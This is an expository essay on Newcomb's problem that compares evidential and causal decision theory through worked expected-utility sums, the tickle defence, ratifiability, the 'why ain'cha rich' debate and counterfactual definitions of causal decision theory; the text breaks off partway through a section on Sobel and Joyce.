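# What “Causal” Means in the Dispute over Newcomb's Problem

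## Newcomb's problem and the two arguments about it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). In the problem, someone has predicted what you will do and set out your prizes based on that prediction. Two principles of choice that both seem sound then support opposite choices, and philosophers still disagree about which principle to restrict.

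Rival theories of rational choice grew out of that disagreement. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) weights each outcome by how far the act would bring it about. Under functional decision theory (FDT), one of the "logical" decision theories that the Alignment Forum article *Newcomb's Problem* introduces, you look for the output of your decision function that would lead to the best outcome. EDT and CDT agree in most everyday choices, because an act that is good evidence for a result usually also helps to produce it. In Newcomb's problem they disagree, which raises the question of what "bring about" means.

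### The set-up

Two boxes are in front of you. One holds $1,000. The other, the opaque box, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing). A being whose predictions you have great confidence in has already predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would two-box or choose at random. You know all of this, and you want as much money as you can get.

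Craig (1987) reports in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* that the being in Nozick's problem has never been wrong about you. Nozick only later let you see the $1,000 through the side of its box, to sharpen one of the arguments, but most retellings now include this detail from the start.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

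People tend to find one answer obvious and then discover that others find the opposite answer obvious. Of the first 148 readers who sent *Scientific American* a solution, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, according to Nozick's count in Gardner's 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. The rest proposed ways to cheat or thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39% chose both boxes and 31% chose one.

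### One formula, two sums

Both theories start from expected utility. A credence is a degree of belief, treated as a probability. A utility is a number for how much you value an outcome; here one dollar counts as one unit. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, writes the shared scheme like this, where A is an act, O ranges over outcomes and V(O) is the value of an outcome:

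U(A) = Σ Cr_A(O) × V(O)

You should choose an act with the highest U. Cr_A stands for your credences under the supposition that you do A, but the formula doesn't specify how to suppose this. EDT and CDT share the values, the multiplication and the rule of picking the largest total, so when they disagree about an act, they must disagree about Cr_A.

Under EDT, you suppose an act in the way you would take in news of it. Cr_A(O) is the ordinary conditional credence Cr(O | A): your credence that A and O are both true, divided by your credence in A. Let the predictor be 99% accurate whichever way you choose. Then:

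- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected value, and it would still have the higher value with a far less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One-boxing is therefore worth more whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. If the predictor is better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other, one-boxing is worth more when your credence in a full box given one-boxing exceeds your credence in a full box given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

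These figures assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to you however many you have. William Riker, a political scientist, wrote to the magazine suggesting that one-boxers and two-boxers merely have different utility curves for money. Nozick replied in Gardner's column that two people could make the same choices in every ordinary gamble over money and still choose differently here. That seems right, and it rules out the easiest way of dissolving the problem.

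CDT comes in several versions, but standard CDT, the version most of the dispute concerns, has you vary your physical act and hold the past fixed. The being filled the opaque box, or didn't, before you chose. So your credence that the box is full should be the same whether you suppose one-boxing or two-boxing. Call that credence x:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000x
- Two-boxing: 1,001,000x + 1,000(1 − x) = 1,000,000x + 1,000

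Two-boxing is ahead by 1,000, whatever x is. Three values of x show how the causal sum relates to the evidential one.

| Credence that the opaque box is full | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| 0.50 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Someone who is sure she will two-box should set x at 0.01, and she then expects 11,000, the same figure EDT assigns to two-boxing. So the two sides can agree about how much a two-boxer will probably take home, but they disagree about which cells to compare. EDT compares the 990,000 in the top row with the 11,000 in the bottom row. CDT compares cells within a row, on the grounds that your act cannot move you from one row to another.

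The causal sum contains no term for the predictor's accuracy, so two-boxing still comes out 1,000 ahead when accuracy rises from 99% to 100%. A causal theorist who finds two-boxing compelling at 99% therefore needs some further reason to switch to one-boxing when the predictor is perfect. *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (Leslie, 1991) describes it as a widely held view that one-boxing would be the only rational policy in that case.

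### The case for two-boxing

The dominance argument reaches the causal verdict with no probabilities at all. It has four premises.

1. The opaque box is already full or already empty, and your act makes no difference to which.
2. If the box is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000.
3. If the box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing.
4. If one act has a better outcome than another in every possible state, and the acts make no difference to which state obtains, you should prefer the better act.

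It follows that you should two-box. The payoffs are stipulated, so a one-boxer has to dispute either the claim that the act makes no difference or the principle used to infer from it that you should two-box.

Many of the readers who wrote in replied that if you find the dominance argument convincing, the predictor will have foreseen that, and you will leave with $1,000. Nozick thought this missed the point, because people who follow the dominance argument already expect to get $1,000 and think taking both boxes is the right choice anyway.

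The better-informed-self argument starts from what you would do if you could see into the opaque box. You would know whether it was full or empty, and either way you would know that two-boxing paid more, so you would two-box. You can work this out now, without looking. The argument's other premise is that you should choose what you know you would choose with more information about the boxes. It follows that you should two-box.

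Nozick illustrated this with an onlooker who can see into the opaque box from the far side. Whatever she sees, she hopes you take both boxes, and you know this. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* replaces the onlooker with a friend who has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so you can follow her advice without waiting for the signal, and the same reasoning applies even if you have no such friend.

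A one-boxer should dispute the premise about deferring to your better-informed self, though it is more plausible than it may look. It is compatible with cases in which you rightly choose something your better-informed self would never choose. If miners are trapped in one of two shafts and you don't know which, it may be best to block neither shaft against the flood, although anyone who knew where the miners were would block that shaft. You have nothing to defer to in this case, because you don't know which shaft your informed self would block. In Newcomb's problem, you know exactly what your informed self would choose. A one-boxer can reply that being better informed would have a drawback, because someone who would two-box on seeing the contents is the sort of person for whom the being has probably left the box empty.

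An exercise in the same chapter illustrates that drawback. The being threatens to show you the contents of the opaque box unless you pay 100,000, and the reader has to explain why you should pay under EDT. Once you know the contents, even EDT favours two-boxing, because your choice can no longer change your beliefs about the box. You can foresee this, so if the predictor is 95% accurate, including about people who have seen inside, your expected payoff is 51,000 if you are shown the contents and 950,000 − 100,000 = 850,000 if you pay and one-box. Causal theorists regard paying to avoid free, relevant information as a clear sign of error. A one-boxer can accept the result and point to the higher expected payoff.

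### Why one-boxers are not persuaded

The case for one-boxing rests on past results. Nearly everyone who has one-boxed has left with $1 million, and nearly everyone who has two-boxed has left with $1,000. Craig reports Nozick's point that if you take both boxes, a bystander could reasonably offer long odds that you will get only $1,000, and that if there were a delay before you received the money, you ought to offer the same bet yourself. If getting money is the only aim, it's strange to call one-boxing irrational when one-boxers reliably end up with more.

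Causal theorists reply that this compares people who were offered different things. Most one-boxers were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers were choosing between nothing and $1,000. On this view, the one-boxers were lucky in what their boxes contained, and each then gave up $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* concedes that it may well be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before any prediction is made, even though one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose.

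William Bamberger, an economist among Gardner's correspondents, made much the same diagnosis. He thought one-boxers were computing the average payoffs of two groups of people when they should have been computing the payoffs of the alternatives open to one person. Nozick agreed that this was the right place to look but did not think it settled anything, because the difficulty is how to work out the probabilities for one person, which is again the question about Cr_A.

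### Three senses of independence

Everyone in the dispute accepts that dominance reasoning needs some restriction. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail her exam, and that either way she'll have more fun if she doesn't study. Not studying dominates studying, but the reasoning is bad because studying affects whether she passes. The states she used, passing and failing, are not independent of her acts. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes three things that "independent" might mean.

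- **Logical independence**: every combination of act and state is logically possible.
- **Probabilistic independence**: the probability of the state conditional on the act equals its unconditional probability.
- **Causal independence**: whether you do the act has no causal influence on whether the state obtains.

Logical independence is too weak a test, since it is logically possible to study and fail or to skip studying and pass. Either of the other two tests reveals the student's error. In Newcomb's problem, those two tests give different results. You can see this by describing the states in two ways, either by whether the opaque box is full or by whether the prediction is correct.

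| States | Logically independent of your act? | Probabilistically independent? | Causally independent? | Does two-boxing dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box full / box empty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction correct / incorrect | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Your choice correlates strongly with whether the box is full but doesn't affect it. The prediction is 99% likely to be correct whichever choice you make, so its correctness is probabilistically independent of your choice. You still affect its correctness, because the prediction has already been made and your choice makes it true or false. If the states are defined by whether the prediction is correct, neither choice dominates, because two-boxing pays less than one-boxing if the prediction is correct ($1,000 against $1,000,000) and more if it is incorrect ($1,001,000 against $0).

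The simplest formula for expected utility weights the value of each outcome by your unconditional credence in the state that yields it. If the states must be probabilistically independent of your choice, you have to use the correct/incorrect division, which gives 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. If they must instead be causally independent of it, you have to use the full/empty division, which puts two-boxing ahead by 1,000. So each side can accuse the other of making the student's mistake.

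Nozick was once drawn to the evidential requirement but gave it up because of a case about inheritance. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S carried a gene that kills people in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship; T did not. The man slightly prefers graduate school to a career in baseball, whether or not he will die young. In Craig's reconstruction, the values are −20 for graduate school and −25 for baseball if S is the father, and 100 and 95 if T is. Choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is his father, but Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because the man's choice cannot change who his father was. Dominance still seems to be the right guide, even though the states depend probabilistically on the act.

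Nozick concluded that what matters is whether the acts "influence or affect" the states. The argument for two-boxing does not depend on the states being settled before you choose. It would be just as good if the being filled the box afterward, as long as it followed its earlier prediction. Nozick also warned that a clear case does not automatically decide an unclear one. Anyone who argues from the father's case to the boxes must explain why the boxes seem harder, without citing a difference that might justify a different answer.

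The dominance argument adds less support to CDT than its fame suggests. Kment shows that any theory of the common form has its own dominance principle. If your credence in each state under either act equals your unconditional credence in it, both sums use the same weights, so an act that does better in every state must get the higher total. For EDT, this condition holds when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. For standard CDT, it holds when you are certain that the acts don't affect the states. An evidentialist can therefore accept dominance reasoning wherever her own condition holds and reject it in Newcomb's problem. Kment also thinks the causal version is too permissive and needs a further restriction. The father case is better evidence for CDT, since its intuitive appeal doesn't depend on already accepting either theory. But it relies heavily on the word "influence",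 which Nozick admitted using without much attention to precision.

### The smoking gene and the copy

Two further cases share the structure of Newcomb's problem without the boxes. The smoking gene comes from an explanation that tobacco companies once promoted for the link between smoking and cancer. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. The gene is then a common cause: it produces both things and so correlates them, though neither causes the other. Let smoking without cancer be worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. Let your credence in cancer be 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you don't. The evidential sums are:

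- Smoking: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- Abstaining: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

On these numbers EDT recommends giving up smoking, a harmless pleasure in this case, because smoking would be bad news. CDT uses the same credence in cancer for both acts, so smoking comes out ahead by 1 whatever that credence is. Most people side with CDT here, including many who would one-box. Defenders of EDT tend to question the numbers, on the grounds that a person who already knows how much she wants to smoke may learn nothing more about her genes from smoking.

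The other case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners who cannot communicate must each confess or stay silent. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight years. Whatever your partner does, you serve less time by confessing. Suppose, though, that you are 80% confident that your partner will choose as you do. The evidential value of silence is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4, and that of confessing is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, so EDT favours silence. With these prison terms, EDT favours silence whenever your confidence in a match is above two thirds.

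If the partner is instead an exact copy of you, in an identical cell and certain to do whatever you do, then under EDT the choice is between one year and five, so you should stay silent. Under standard CDT, you assign some probability q to the copy confessing and hold it fixed whichever option you consider, so confessing saves you an expected 1 + 2q years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and also David Lewis, with the observation that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each of them, with the other twin's choice in place of the box's contents. In the copy case, though, the choices match because the same reasoning takes place in both cells, without any prediction or any message between them.

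## Evidential dependence and whether it needs causal notions

The definition of EDT uses no causal terms. If EDT's recommendations were good in every case, decision theory could do without causation, and nobody would have to explain what "bring about" means in Newcomb's problem. Critics object that EDT confuses producing a good result with producing evidence of one. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, thinks this objection leaves evidentialists two options. They can defend one-boxing and similar choices outright, or try to show that EDT, properly applied, already respects causal considerations.

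### Jeffrey's rule and the value of news

Richard Jeffrey gave EDT its classic form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He treated acts as propositions, which you can believe to some degree just as you can believe that it will rain. Take any partition S₁, …, Sₙ, meaning a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Then for any proposition A in which you have some credence:

V(A) = Σ Cr(Sᵢ | A) × V(A & Sᵢ)

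The value of A, V(A), is the average value of the ways A could be true, each weighted by how likely you would think it on learning A. Philosophers call V "news value" because it measures how welcome it would be to learn that A is true. The formula applies in the same way to the news that it rained and that you took both boxes. EDT adds only that you should choose the available act with the highest V.

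Because the weights are conditional on the act, the states don't have to be independent of it in any sense. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for the student who decides not to study. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. The total for studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the total for not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so her decision is a mistake. Jeffrey's rule gives this result without using any causal notions. It also gives the same total for every partition, so one-boxing in Newcomb's problem comes to 990,000 whether the states are the contents of the box or the correctness of the prediction.

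The textbook gives two more arguments for EDT. First, probabilistic independence has an exact definition, while causal influence is notoriously hard to define. Second, V(A) is how desirable you find A, so a causal theorist has to say that rational people sometimes choose an act they find less desirable than an available alternative. Lewis granted that EDT was simple, elegant and economical, but thought it commended "an irrational policy of managing the news".

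The smoking gene case shows what he meant. With the numbers used earlier, V is −2 for abstaining and −7 for smoking, and those values would not change if smoking caused the cancer. But if the gene causes it, abstaining means giving up a pleasure only to avoid a piece of evidence about your health.

Ignoring the news an act brings can also lead to bad choices. In a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and is fairly sure he isn't one, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press. If Paul weights the outcomes by his present credences, as CDT requires, he should press. If he counts the news that pressing would bring, he should not. *Egan and Agents* reports that philosophers without training in decision theory strongly favoured not pressing in its author's informal poll. Gallow, in *The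 Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), accordingly makes a narrower complaint than Lewis's. He thinks EDT manages the wrong kind of news, because it gives an act credit for good news about what nature has already provided.

### The tickle defence

Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells replied that EDT gives the right advice once you account for what you know about yourself. The gene in the story causes smoking by causing a desire to smoke, and people can usually tell whether they have a strong desire to smoke. The argument is called the tickle defence, after the noticeable feeling that indicates the gene. Here are invented figures for 800 people, chosen to yield the same 80% and 20% as before.

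| | Smokers | Smokers who get cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong desire to smoke | 350 | 315 (90%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| No strong desire | 50 | 5 (10%) | 350 | 35 (10%) |
| Everyone | 400 | 320 (80%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

If you knew nothing about yourself, the bottom row would be your best guide and you should abstain under EDT. But you know which of the upper rows you belong to. Say you crave a cigarette. Your credence in cancer is already 0.9, and it stays there whether you smoke or not, because the craving has told you everything about the gene that smoking could. With C for cancer, S for smoking and D for the desire:

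Cr(C | S & D) = Cr(C | not-S & D) = Cr(C | D)

Philosophers say that D "screens off" S from C. For someone with the craving, smoking is now worth 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 1 = −8, and abstaining is worth 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0 = −9. For someone without the craving, the values are 0 and −1. Smoking is better by 1 in both cases, as it is under CDT.

The screening doesn't have to be perfect. With these utilities, EDT still favours smoking as long as smoking raises your credence in cancer by less than 0.1 once you have allowed for your desire. But the defence does need the gene to work through something you can detect before you choose. If the gene also weakened your resistance to cravings in a way you couldn't notice, smoking would still raise your credence in cancer, and EDT would favour abstaining again if the increase were more than 0.1.

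In Newcomb's problem, the margin is a hundred times smaller. EDT recommends two-boxing only if one-boxing raises your credence that the box is full by less than 0.001, so self-knowledge would have to remove almost the whole correlation. It is also hard to see what the tickle could be, since one-boxers and two-boxers want money equally and differ in which argument persuades them.

Eells proposed a more general sign, the metatickle, which consists of facts about an agent's own beliefs and desires. He assumed that whatever the predictor detects in a rational agent can make her one-box only by giving her beliefs and desires that make one-boxing look best. Once she knows those beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence of what the predictor detected. But if she also knows her decision rule, she can work out what she will do, and it's unclear what remains for her to decide. Lewis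 argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that anyone still deliberating must be unsure of her credences, her utilities or the standard of rationality she will follow. If she is certain that she will two-box, her credence in one-boxing is zero. Her credence in a full box given one-boxing is then undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

The same difficulty can arise without a predictor. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, you must decide whether to vote. Voting lowers your utility by 1, while your candidate's victory is worth 100 and her defeat −100. The chance that your vote decides the election is about 0.0001, so its causal benefit is at most about 0.02, and under CDT you should stay at home. But you think that 1–2% of her supporters will decide as you do, for the same reasons. If learning that you vote would raise your credence in her victory by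 more than half a percentage point, then under EDT you should vote. Your evidence about what those supporters will do is the conclusion you reach, so you don't have it until you have finished reasoning, whereas you could notice a craving beforehand.

Huttegger mainly objects that Eells and Jeffrey say too little about how deliberation works. He describes it as a loop in which leaning towards one-boxing raises your credence that the box is full, which can change the expected utilities and, in turn, how you lean. On each pass, you take account of some of the evidence that your act would have provided. Brian Skyrms showed that, even on Eells's and Jeffrey's assumptions, this process doesn't reliably make EDT and CDT agree. Huttegger drops one of those assumptions and gets wider agreement. The two theories then conflict only for people who expect not to be fully effective as agents.

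### Ratifiability

Jeffrey thought that the credences behind a choice are the ones you hold at the end of deliberation. In the 1983 edition of his book he turned this idea into a test. Let dA be the proposition that you have decided on A. Then A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

V(A | dA) ≥ V(B | dA), where V(B | dA) = Σ Cr(Sᵢ | B & dA) × V(B & Sᵢ)

An act is ratifiable if it still looks best once you suppose that you have decided on it. Comparing it with the other acts under that supposition makes sense only if there is some chance that you decide on one act and do another, perhaps through a slip of the hand.

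Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate about decisions and has no special insight into slips. If you decide to one-box, your credence that the box is full is 0.99 whichever act you then perform. One-boxing is then worth 990,000 and two-boxing 991,000, so one-boxing fails the test. If you decide to two-box, the values are 10,000 and 11,000, so two-boxing passes. A causal theorist gets the same figures when x, the credence that the box is full, is 0.99 or 0.01, but here they come from conditional credences alone.

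The result depends on what the predictor foresees. If it foresees the act itself with 99% accuracy, even when you slip and act against your decision, then one-boxing has an expected value of 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000, whichever you decided on. In this case, one-boxing passes the test and two-boxing fails it.

Ratifiability can also cost money, as a case from the same textbook shows. You may take one of three boxes, and a very reliable predictor has filled two of them.

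| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

Under Jeffrey's original rule you should take the red box, which will almost certainly pay £120. But once you have decided on red, green looks better, and once you have decided on green, both red and transparent look better. Only the transparent box is ratifiable, and it pays £100. An evidentialist can fairly ask why it is rational to take £100 over an almost certain £120.

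### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why they aren't rich. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reproduces a careful version of this challenge by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing and that everyone can see this, so anyone who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem is committed to an option that foreseeably does worse.

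Ahmed takes the first option Huttegger describes. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) he argues that what an act is evidence for should guide the choice, and that causal beliefs have no separate role. He accepts one-boxing and also criticizes the metatickle argument. *Newcomb University*, a comic dialogue, quotes him as saying that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us. His case for EDT also draws on examples of bets on the past, which Kment thinks support the theory, though Kment himself rejects it.

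Causal theorists usually reply that one-boxers and two-boxers were offered different things. The best-known wording of this reply is Lewis's, that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares two-boxers to passengers in economy class, who are generally poorer than those in business class but wouldn't get rich by upgrading.

Lewis would have liked one-boxers to accept this reply on their own terms, but he concluded that they don't have to. Suppose the predictor instead promises the million to whoever makes the choice that is irrational by evidential standards. Whichever choice that is, making it becomes strong evidence of getting the million, which makes it rational by those standards. If the two choices are tied, nobody gets the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and they aren't tied. The promise is therefore contradictory, and an evidentialist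 can deny that a predictor could knowingly reward irrationality in this way. Lewis called the result a standoff.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), tries to refute this argument. He points out that its "average return" is just V under another name, so a causal theorist won't grant that the best choice maximizes it. He thinks the argument does better as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers end up richer, and the best explanation is that they choose rationally. To test this, he imagines an observer who puts a million in the opaque box of anyone with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take both, the one-boxers will be richer, but only because of their eye colour. In Newcomb's problem, whatever brain state the predictor scans for plays the same role as eye colour, so the one-boxers' greater wealth can also be explained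 by the two groups' unequal opportunities.

*Riches and Rationality* brings in a version of the problem where both boxes are transparent, and evidentialists already accept something like this there. Once you can see the money, you should take both boxes under EDT too. People who still leave the $1,000 behind will usually be richer, because the predictor will usually have foreseen their choice and filled their boxes, but evidentialists don't admire that choice.

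A one-boxer can still object to how Wells defines opportunity. He counts the contents of the box as part of your circumstances because you have no causal control over them, and whether causal control is what matters is the point in dispute. His own case against EDT avoids this objection. A fair coin puts either a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice in a box, which you may take for free or buy for $3,000. A predictor has foreseen which you will do and set a light:

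- If the box holds the check and the predictor foresaw that you would take it for free, the light is on.
- If it holds the invoice and the predictor foresaw that you would buy, the light is off.
- Otherwise a second coin toss settles whether the light is on.

You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look.

With a perfect predictor, an evidentialist who sees the light on expects $3,000 from buying the box, since buying would mean that it holds the check, and about $2,667 from taking it for free. If the light is off, she expects to lose about $3,667 by buying and $4,000 by taking the box for free. So she would buy either way, and over many rounds buyers lose $2,000 on average. Foreseeing this, she pays not to look and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal theorist with the same even chance of a check looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000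 on average.

Ahmed answered in 2020 that the comparison is unfair, because the two players have different beliefs about what they will do at the second stage. Weatherson replies that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about their boxes, so this standard would rule out the original argument too. He adds a case in which the players have the same beliefs when they first choose differently. You see a fair coin land and say "Up" or "Down", and then a demon who has predicted your strategy guesses how it landed. After heads, everyone says "Up", which pays 400 if the demon guesses wrong and 40 if it guesses right. After tails, an evidentialist says "Down" for a near-certain 44, but this strategy lets the demon infer how the coin landed from what she says, so she averages 42. Someone who follows a version of CDT that Gallow defends says "Up" both times, so the demon can't infer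 how the coin landed, and she averages 127.

If Weatherson cuts the prize of 400 to anything below 60, the evidentialist does better again, even though that prize is irrelevant to the only choice the players make differently. I think the result of a test of rational choice shouldn't depend on such a prize.

 

### A causal graph that includes the agent

The computer scientist Paul Christiano defends EDT differently in *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, arguing that an evidential agent with a good enough model of the world will reproduce causal reasoning without taking causation as basic. His argument uses causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects.

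1. Suppose your credences fit some causal graph that includes your own decision-making. Call your decision X, the outcome you care about Y, and all the inputs to your decision Z.
2. Your decision can correlate with Y because it affects Y, or because something earlier affects both.
3. Anything earlier that affects your decision has to do so through one of its inputs.
4. If you hold all of Z fixed, you block those earlier routes, and the only correlation left between X and Y runs forward from your decision.
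5. Conditioning on "I choose X after receiving inputs Z" therefore gives the same answer as an intervention, which sets X from outside and cuts the arrows leading into it.

Christiano's argument extends the tickle defence from one desire to all the inputs to a decision, and it has the same weakness, which is that people can't observe all of those inputs. He treats causal reasoning as a shortcut to the answer they would reach if they could. A commenter on his post objected that if you don't know some of the inputs, your act is evidence about them, and an evidentialist has no reason to ignore that evidence.

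Another commenter raised the problem that two different causal graphs, A → B → C and A ← B ← C, fit exactly the same statistics. In both, the three variables correlate, and A and C become independent once you know B. But setting A would affect C only in the first graph. An agent who has only the statistics seems unable to tell which graph describes her world.

The reply in the same discussion was that the model also includes the agent's own decision. Adding it to the two graphs gives decision → A → B → C and decision → A ← B ← C. The decision correlates with C in the first graph, but in the second it is independent of C unless the agent already knows A. The statistics now differ, and EDT gives the right advice in each case.

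That reply works only if you know that A isn't an input to your decision. The reversed chain, decision ← A ← B ← C, has the same statistics as the first graph, but in it your decision affects none of the three. Another commenter objected more generally that knowing which variables are inputs to a decision looks like causal knowledge. The answer was that an agent under any theory must have access to her inputs before she can decide. This is true of the observations she consciously uses, but less clearly true of everything else that shapes her choice.

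Even with full knowledge of the physical inputs, Christiano's agent would not always follow standard CDT. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, compute the same function at the same moment. If you don't know the answer, your credences about the two displays stay correlated even after you condition on all the physical facts about both machines. To fit those credences, a graph needs an extra common cause for the correct result of the calculation. Christiano's agent would treat an exact copy's choice as correlated with her own in the same way, so she would stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma with that copy.

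## Counterfactuals and the first definitions of causal decision theory

Philosophers who favour two-boxing wanted a rule that recommends it however little you know about yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the first such rule to a letter that Robert Stalnaker sent to Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker kept the shared formula for expected utility but changed the weights. EDT uses your credence in an outcome O conditional on an act A, whereas he used your credence in the conditional "if I were to do A, O would happen". Philosophers call this conditional a counterfactual, even if you may still do A, and write it A □→ O.

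The two weights can differ greatly. In the smoking gene case, your credence in cancer conditional on smoking is 0.8. But if the gene always causes cancer and nothing else does, then "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer" and "if I were to abstain, I would get cancer" are both true exactly when you have the gene. Your credence in each counterfactual therefore equals your credence that you have the gene, so the risk of cancer gives you no reason to prefer either act.

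### Gibbard and Harper's sum

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, turned Stalnaker's suggestion into a published theory. When you weigh a major decision, Gibbard and Harper think, it is rational to ask of each act what would happen if you performed it. Their formula is

U(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ O) × V(O)

In Newcomb's problem, one pair of counterfactuals is true if the opaque box is full and another if it is empty. You don't know which, but your credence in the first pair must equal x, your credence that the box is full. So the formula gives the totals that standard CDT needs:

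- One-boxing: Cr(one-box □→ $1,000,000) × 1,000,000 + Cr(one-box □→ $0) × 0 = 1,000,000x
- Two-boxing: Cr(two-box □→ $1,001,000) × 1,001,000 + Cr(two-box □→ $1,000) × 1,000 = 1,000,000x + 1,000

The formula works only if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the problem with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you bought it, you would lose either $99 or $100. But there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed, in which case "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Your credence in each is then zero, so the sum is zero, and buying the bet looks as good as refusing it.

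### Lewis's and Skyrms's partitions

Lewis did not believe that such facts always exist, so in 1981 he put the uncertainty somewhere else. He divided the possibilities into dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account, K, of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on your present acts. His formula is

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × V(A & K)

Here V is Jeffrey's news value. Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses, which differ over what each act would bring you.

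| | Credence | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| K₁ (the box is full) | x | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| K₂ (the box is empty) | 1 − x | $0 | $1,000 |

Both totals come out exactly as under Gibbard and Harper's formula.

Lewis's version also isolates the disagreement with EDT. On the same partition, Jeffrey's rule is V(A) = Σ Cr(K | A) × V(A & K), which differs from Lewis's only in using Cr(K | A) instead of Cr(K). An evidentialist weights K₁ by 0.99 when she evaluates one-boxing and by 0.01 when she evaluates two-boxing. Lewis weights it by x both times, on the grounds that you have no influence over which dependency hypothesis is true.

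Lewis then proposed that each dependency hypothesis is a set of counterfactuals about objective chances, one for each act. This gives the coin bet a value even if there is no fact about how the coin would land. If you bought the bet, the chance of heads would be one half, so the bet is worth −$99.50. Lewis was more tentative about this proposal than about the formula itself, and accepted it "not without misgivings". Gallow thinks he was worried that even the chances might be indeterminate. The philosopher James Joyce later gave an example. If you had one more child than you ever actually have, what would be the chance of her becoming a dentist? Nothing about the actual world seems to determine that chance.

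Brian Skyrms wanted to rely on counterfactuals as little as possible, because he found them ambiguous. His K's describe the factors outside your influence at the time of the decision. A second partition, C, describes factors you may influence:

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × [Σ Cr(C | K & A) × V(C & K & A)]

The outer sum runs over factors you can't influence and the inner sum over those you might. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box belong in K. The contents and your act together determine your payoff, so the inner sum reduces to a single term and the totals match Lewis's. But Skyrms has to know which factors you can't influence before he can write down the partition.

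### Moving credence to the nearest world

Howard Sobel and Joyce gave the most general definition. They start from possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be. To suppose an act, you take the credence you have in each world and move it to the world or worlds that would be actual if you did the act. The expected utility is the average value of the worlds under these new credences:

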